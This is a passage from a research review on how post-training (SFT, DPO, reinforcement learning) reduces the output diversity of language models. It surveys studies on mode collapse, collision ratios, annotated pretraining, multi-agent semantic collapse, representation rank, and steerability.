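Think and Instruct also finish close together, with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. If the SFT data determined the final level, two such different datasets should have produced different levels. Karouzos and colleagues write that the data affect when and how sharply a model loses diversity but not the level it reaches. On that reading, the shared recipe of SFT, DPO and RLVR determines how much diversity is lost. But two related lineages are weak evidence that models trained this way all end at a similar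 level, and the averages hide differences between tasks. On TL;DR, Think kept 46% of the base model's diversity and Instruct 59%, while on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, Think kept 52% and Instruct 35%.

RL-Zero's 93% does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT and DPO, because most of these models had learned little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model, and five of the six solved fewer than 3% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The sixth, which trained for longer on code, solved 66.5%, up from the base model's 1.6%. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but the distance between its correct answers was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model and 0.091 for Instruct.

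Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty, as RL-Zero does, might keep diversity from falling as low. But the reinforcement-learning stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, and in theory a model trained using GRPO without one eventually settles on a single answer. A better test would be to train the base model on the same number of SFT examples from either two teachers or twenty, with the same prompts and format, and then put both versions through identical DPO and RLVR.

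### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

A smaller experiment comes close to the SFT half of that test. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories, which covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions. In a second series, they varied the number of personas from 8 to 23. Models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. Since the method and the amount of data stayed fixed, this is direct evidence for the narrow-data hypothesis as it applies to outputs, though only for one kind of text.

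More data of the same narrow kind makes things worse. Among the models that Springer and colleagues trained, those that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and so did those that had seen more of it. This may explain a pattern in the released Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, where larger base models write more varied stories than small ones but larger instruction-tuned models write less varied ones. A larger model can copy a narrow dataset more exactly. (The released models also went through preference training, so that comparison doesn't isolate SFT.)

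If SFT copies the variety of its examples, it should be able to raise diversity too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question coincide. If a source gives answer a with probability p(a), the chance of a match is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

and the collision ratio R is the model's C divided by that of the people it should imitate. Suppose people choose among three survey options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so C is 0.38. A model that chooses them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has a C of 0.665 and an R of 1.75, which indicates mode collapse. A model that picks at random has an R of about 0.88. That is over-dispersion, meaning that the model's answers are more varied than people's.

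Four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time in the role of a member of some demographic group. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 real responses, the medians of all four models were within 10% of 1 on every survey. With fewer responses, the one model that began near 1 got worse, and its median rose to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before it recovered.

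For programming problems, where exact matches are rare, the researchers compared the structure of programs instead. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers had submitted, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the diversity of all four models towards the human level.

A short theorem explains why a close fit has this effect. For a human distribution p and a model distribution q,

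|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence on the right is the one that SFT reduces. If it falls to 0.01, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. The result concerns only the amount of variety, so a model that gave the three survey options probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the reverse of people's, would have a perfect collision ratio even though its distribution of answers would be wrong.

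These results fit Instruct's partial recovery, and they make it unlikely that post-training permanently limits a model's diversity. But the method requires a sample from a suitable population. A survey provides one, while it is much less clear whose jokes or political views a general assistant should match, or in what proportions.

### Annotations that preserve pretraining's variety

Springer and colleagues instead take the target variety from pretraining, which already covers an enormous range of subjects. They split a response into a plan z, such as its topic and setting, and the text y that carries out the plan. For a prompt x,

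P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all plans, R is now the probability of each plan, and Q is the probability of the text given the plan. Suppose a base model asked for an animal story would choose a fox 40% of the time, a badger 35% and an otter 25%, but 90% of the stories in the fine-tuning data are about foxes. Ordinary SFT teaches the model to write better stories (a change in Q) and also to write mostly about foxes (a change in R). The aim is to learn the first and avoid the second.

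One language model labels passages of the pretraining text with short tags for topic, location, characters and so on, and a new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. In post-training, each example response also comes with tags, but the tags do not count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write a response that fits its tags, but is not directly trained to favour the tags that are common in the fine-tuning data. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a set of tags and then a story to match.

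The table gives the average entropy of eight properties of the stories, such as genre and location, so higher numbers mean more variety.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, annotated pretraining | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated pretraining and post-training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

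In the largest model, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the ordinary base model, and it lost no diversity relative to its own annotated base model. Its average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. Without the tags at inference, the largest model's diversity score fell to 7.01, so the diversity depends on choosing a plan first.

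The method requires developers to annotate the text before pretraining. When Springer and colleagues annotated only the post-training data, the one-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, not far above ordinary SFT. The models are also small, and their varied stories are not always good. In one example, the tags "world-building" and "global issues" led to a muddled story about crime and a decline in "the medical field". Still, the method produced more diverse outputs than ordinary SFT at the same judged quality. Both used the same SFT examples, so narrow data need not produce equally narrow outputs if the training method limits what the model copies from them.

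### Preferences already in the base model

All these comparisons treat the base model as the varied starting point. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that base models already have strong preferences, which SFT reveals and amplifies. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base model's completions varied widely, with images from rubber bands to worms. When they put the chatbot-like phrase "Sure! Happy to help." in front, without changing any weights, 87% of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same phrase in front, the Olmo 3 base model compared time to a thief in 85% of cases.

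They also fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model then favoured a particular image for four of the five subjects they tested, although none of those images had appeared in the added metaphors. Next they added one metaphor per subject. When that metaphor used the model's favourite image, the image made up 48–92% of the results. The model did not adopt the food image from metaphors such as "Time is a sandwich", and most often still wrote about rivers.

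Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits this claim, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. Springer and colleagues' story sets contain far more examples, with thousands per topic. A few examples may therefore bring out what the model already prefers, while many can replace it. Fortier and colleagues compared the stages of post-training on 100 open-ended requests, but their experiments with SFT data covered only metaphors and used a small SFT set. They also did not search the pretraining text for the source of the preferences.

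Their prompting result also affects the Olmo 3 percentages. If the base model's diversity depends so much on how a prompt begins, so does the loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to SFT. An assistant-like prompt would probably lower the base model's score and make the loss look smaller. Pretraining text may also contain chatbot conversations, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason the Qwen3 base model converged with less prompting.

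### Models that converge in conversation

Outputs can also become less varied without any training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds, with no topic, task or outside information. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each. The conversations kept adding new words, but their meaning soon stopped moving away from where it had started. The average cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.192, and Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely in meaning. The clearer finding is that the models stop exploring new meanings, since the variety of meaning within a stretch of conversation fell only slightly, by 0.020 on a scale that runs up to 1.

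Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different prompts, mixtures of models, more participants and random interruptions. None reliably widened the range of meaning while keeping the text coherent. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its conversations became less varied in meaning. Reinforcement learning for diversity made conversations differ more from each other, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

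*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in group idea generation to how the agents interact. Interaction can't be the whole cause, because Kong and colleagues saw the same levelling-off when a single model kept reading its own output. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of converging opinions, therefore compares each group with solo runs of the same agents over the same number of rounds, which separates each model's own drift from the others' influence.

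Kong and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that whatever is already in the conversation becomes more likely to recur. In a Llama model, many of the attention heads that grew stronger over the rounds behave like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In 61.1% of 759 such cases, the copied token was the model's top prediction.

No weights change during the conversation, so this loss of diversity is not model collapse, and post-training can't be its immediate cause. Post-training could still have made the models prone to it. Kong and colleagues tested this by using two models fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests, and by adjusting a model's activations to make it less eager to agree. Neither change helped. But they did not compare a base model with its own post-trained versions, so the data and objectives of post-training remain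 possible contributors. Running the same conversations with the Olmo 3 models from before and after each post-training stage would measure how much each stage contributes.

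## Do a model's representations collapse when its outputs do?

Karouzos and colleagues measured finished answers, so their results don't show what happened to the Olmo 3 models' internal vectors. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked such vectors in other open models through pretraining and each stage of post-training. They found that the vectors' effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, the stages in which the Olmo 3 models lost most of their output diversity.

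### Compression during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues took versions of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved during pretraining, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran each version on about 15,000 passages of web text and computed the effective rank of the last layer's vectors at the final token of each passage. Training loss fell steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

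- **Warm-up.** Rank falls sharply while the learning rate is still increasing. Models at this stage write repetitive text that ignores the context.
- **Expansion.** Rank doubles or triples, and the model learns which short phrases are common in its training data.
- **Compression.** Rank falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions.

One study measured memory for phrases by comparing the Pythia models' probabilities with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts what followed it there. About 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter on the study's questions. Agreement with the lookup model peaked near the end of the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after that, during the compression phase.

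Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Across saved versions of six models, higher SciQ accuracy went with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy and rank both changed as training went on, so the correlations don't establish that compression helps. But compression did no obvious damage, since accuracy tended to rise as rank fell.

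To find out why rank falls a second time, the researchers analysed a small linear network followed by a linear classifier. With cross-entropy loss, the network went through all three phases only if some classes were much more common than others and the vectors had too few dimensions for the number of classes. If they removed either condition, rank kept rising after the warm-up. With squared-error loss, rank rose and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

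In the small network, effective rank falls while the network is learning to recognise rare classes. The common classes separate first, and the rare ones, which separate later, must share the existing directions. Directions grow in proportion to their current strength, so the strongest one takes up most of the new information. For example, if the variances along two directions grow from 1 and 1 to 9 and 3, effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.75, although the vectors vary more along both.

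Another experiment suggests that the strongest directions matter little. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ dropped from 0.838 to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.849. They conclude that researchers should measure the whole spectrum of variances instead of the top few. The result also exposes a weakness of effective rank, which gives little weight to the weak directions that the answers depended on.

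### Opposite movements in post-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, through post-training. Its effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They suggest that SFT adds directions because the model memorises particular instructions and responses. They also point out that DPO has the same form as a contrastive loss with a single negative example, and such losses push vectors apart.

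The researchers also fine-tuned versions of a small OLMo 2 model saved at different points in pretraining. Versions with more pretraining fitted new conversations from the fine-tuning dataset better, but their loss on conversations from another dataset levelled off or rose slightly. The researchers link this pattern to the later versions' higher rank, though those versions had also seen more text.

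The fall in rank during RLVR matches what happened to the model's outputs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more problems after 2,400 steps of RLVR than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256 attempts. The rise in rank during SFT is harder to reconcile with studies of outputs. Springer and colleagues, for example, found that the more closely a model fits its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories are.

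One possible reason is that the studies used different models and training data, and none measured both effective rank and the variety of open-ended answers at each stage of one model's training. Effective rank also does not always change in the same direction. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, compared three Qwen models with their base versions and found that post-training lowered effective rank in the later layers by 12–19%. They used artificial token sequences as inputs and did not separate the stages of post-training.

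The inputs may matter for Tülu too. Its effective rank was measured on passages of web text, whereas the output studies used chatbot-style requests. Fortier and colleagues' test with a chatbot-like opening phrase showed that a model can behave very differently in the two settings. The vector at the last token also mainly helps predict the next token, while two stories may not diverge until much later.

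### Variety across prompts and within one prompt

The two measures would differ even for the same model and requests. A model computes the vector at the end of a prompt before it starts sampling an answer, so 16 answers to the same prompt all start from the same vector, whether or not the answers vary. Effective rank at that position can therefore measure only how much the vectors differ between prompts.

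Suppose four prompts ask for stories about a fox, a badger, an otter and a squirrel. Before fine-tuning, the model's vectors for these prompts lie on one line, and the model picks one of four plots at random for any animal. After fine-tuning, the vectors lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the model always gives each animal its own plot.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank across the four prompts | 1 | 3 |
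| Effective number of plots for one prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Effective number of plots over all four prompts | 4 | 4 |

SFT could have a similar effect, because it trains the model to give a particular response to each prompt. A rise in rank also doesn't rule out the loss of some features, because the new directions may offset that loss. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions by finding a common set of features for each pair. SFT had added many features that the base model hardly used and suppressed a considerable number of the base model's own, while reinforcement learning had changed few features. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also describes SFT as more likely than DPO to reorganise inherited representations.

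Researchers studying variety among answers to one prompt need vectors from after the answers have begun to diverge. The method in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at this point. It generates several answers in parallel and, at every token, adds a different vector to each answer's activations, chosen to increase the volume that the activations span. For two vectors of length 1, this volume is an area, which is 1 if they are at right angles but only 0.17 if they are 10° apart.

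The method produced more varied outputs than ordinary sampling in software test-case generation and scientific discovery, without lowering quality. This is evidence that the spread of activations within a prompt affects how varied the outputs are. Because the method acts on a finished model, these results don't show whether post-training had reduced that spread.

### Erased, or still there but unused?

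Even if a model has stopped giving certain answers, it may still represent the information behind them. Li, Zheng and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to a distinction when post-training no longer rewards it:

- It is erased if a linear probe can no longer recover it.
- It is rerouted if a probe can recover it but the model's decisions no longer depend on it.
- It is rescaled if a probe can recover it and decisions still depend on it, but it accounts for less of the variance in the activations.

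Effective rank can't be used to distinguish a layer that has lost information from one that has only rescaled it. Suppose a layer's activations have variance 4 along each of four directions. If the activations along three of them are shrunk to a tenth of their size and the next layer multiplies them by ten, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the layer's effective rank falls from 4 to about 1.18. Li, Zheng and colleagues prove that the same holds for any invertible change of this kind, so a fall in rank alone does not establish a loss of information.

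In the main experiments, the researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by a random process with two hidden variables. In post-training, the reward or the example answers depended on only one variable. The other affected which of several equally correct answers the original model preferred. To test whether decisions still depended on this other variable, they swapped pairs of sequences that differed only in their evidence about it.

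After SFT, a probe was still 98% as good at recovering the part of this information that helps predict the next token, but the model's decisions responded to the second variable only 15% as strongly as before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (β = 1) reached the same reward and left the response at full strength, as the formula for the penalised optimum predicts. Without a penalty, the outputs of the transformers in the main setup collapsed to one answer for each rewarded class, whatever the sequence. Their representations did not collapse, since a probe could still recover the information.

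The researchers saw erasure only when they trained for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, with a strong penalty on large weights. Even then, it affected only information that was not needed for the training objective or next-token prediction. But information that survives can still be hard to use. The less variance it retained, the longer a new linear classifier took to learn from it. After a two-hundredfold reduction in variance, the classifier learned no faster than it would have on an untrained network, even though the information was still almost fully decodable.

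The same researchers found a similar pattern in the Qwen models. Probes recovered the hidden state of the artificial sequences about as well after post-training as before, while effective rank fell. They also trained two Qwen base models with rewards that treated several answers as equal. Without a KL penalty, the models' preferences among those answers became 10 to 20 times stronger on a log-odds scale. A tenfold increase in log-odds turns a 60–40 preference into about 98–2. With a strong enough penalty, the preferences returned to those of the base model.

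In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), small transformers stopped responding to evidence for one kind of rule after 20,000 training steps on data without it. Probes could still detect that evidence in their activations, and returning to the original training restored the response within 200 to 600 steps. This fast recovery suggests that the ability had survived in some form, though the models could also have relearned part of it from the original data.

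These experiments used artificial sequences, and the model's decision was usually a single token, so they don't establish that a chatbot that always compares time to a river still represents other metaphors it could use.

To show that information fails to reach a model's output, researchers also have to compare a probe on the model's internal vector with an equally good probe on its output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a probe succeeds on every one of the model's errors, although no information is missing from the scores. To illustrate with animals, suppose the score for "fox" is always 0, while the score for "badger" is −2 for a fox and −1 for a badger. The model answers "fox" every time. A probe on its internal vector can tell the animals apart, but so can anyone who reads the two scores.

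### Default collapse and the loss of steerability

Users can't run probes on most models, but they can ask for a different answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates two effects that the usual diversity measures combine. In default collapse, a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In-context steerability is the model's ability to adopt another perspective on request. A model could recommend meat dishes by default and still give good vegan recipes when asked.

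The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. For each of six pairs of values, they fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs in total. They then tested the models on new questions, including some about work and family, which were absent from training. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to. In a separate recognition test, the model had to identify which answer matched a described value.

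The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the collapsed models further, on recognition questions only. A judge model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the trained or requested side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
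| Chooses the trained side by default (%) | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows instructions for both sides (%) | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises the answers for both sides (%) | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Free text: default position | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The models lost nearly all of their ability to take the other side in multiple choice, but much less of it in free text. When they were asked to argue against the side they had learned to favour, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leaned towards the requested view. The models could still express the opposing view in their own words, so much of the multiple-choice failure was in selecting an answer.

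Dierking and colleagues ask whether a model that ignores an instruction fails to recognise which answer the instruction calls for, or recognises it but gives the other one. Most steering failures coincided with recognition failures, which favours the first explanation. Recognition training also restored steerability while mostly preserving the default. However, the recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so practice on recognition may have helped with steering. Recognition also ended well above its original level, so the training must have taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

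Recognition and steerability did not always change in the same direction. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Both tests rely on the model's answers, so a model that fails the recognition test might still represent the difference internally.

A model can remain steerable after its default outputs collapse. DPO training collapsed GPT-4.1 mini's default outputs almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% under the weakest pressure and fell below 25% under the strongest. Measuring only the default outputs would have shown little difference between these models.

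They also propose keeping the default itself mixed by adding a penalty when the shares of different perspectives move away from a chosen target. The optimal shares are a weighted geometric average of the target and the shares that ordinary reward training would produce. With equal weights, a target of 50–50 would turn a 99–1 split into about 91–9. In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the model's positions closer to the target while training raised the reward on a different pair of values.

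### What a prompt can restore

An instruction can recover a perspective that a model can still express, but it is much less effective at making repeated, independent answers follow a distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares ten prompts on five tasks with known target distributions. It measures error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Eight prompts elicited one sample per call, some with examples, step-by-step reasoning or a warning about bias, and their average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. For comparison, a model that always answered "heads" when simulating a fair coin would have an error of 0.5.

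The other two prompts asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or as probabilities. Both had an error of only 0.03. The model therefore had the information needed for varied answers, but its separate replies did not reflect it. This helps explain why Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, can recover variety that is lost when the model is repeatedly asked for one answer.

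*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a smaller version of the same gap for human behaviour. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when describing the distribution of a population's responses than when reproducing it through sampling. Models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to show the opposite pattern, so the gap depends partly on how a model is trained.

A user can get around the gap by asking the model for the options and their probabilities, then choosing among them with a random-number generator. This restores variety only among the options the model lists, and it can't bring back a perspective that the model no longer expresses under any instruction. However, a failed prompt doesn't prove that the underlying information is gone. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, instructions failed on almost every multiple-choice question until a little more training made them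 work again.

Training can also reduce the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. In one task from *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt named a parent and several children, gave a probability for each pair of siblings, and asked for one pair. Training the model to follow the stated probabilities removed 47% of its excess error, while the best method that changed only how its output was sampled removed 14%.
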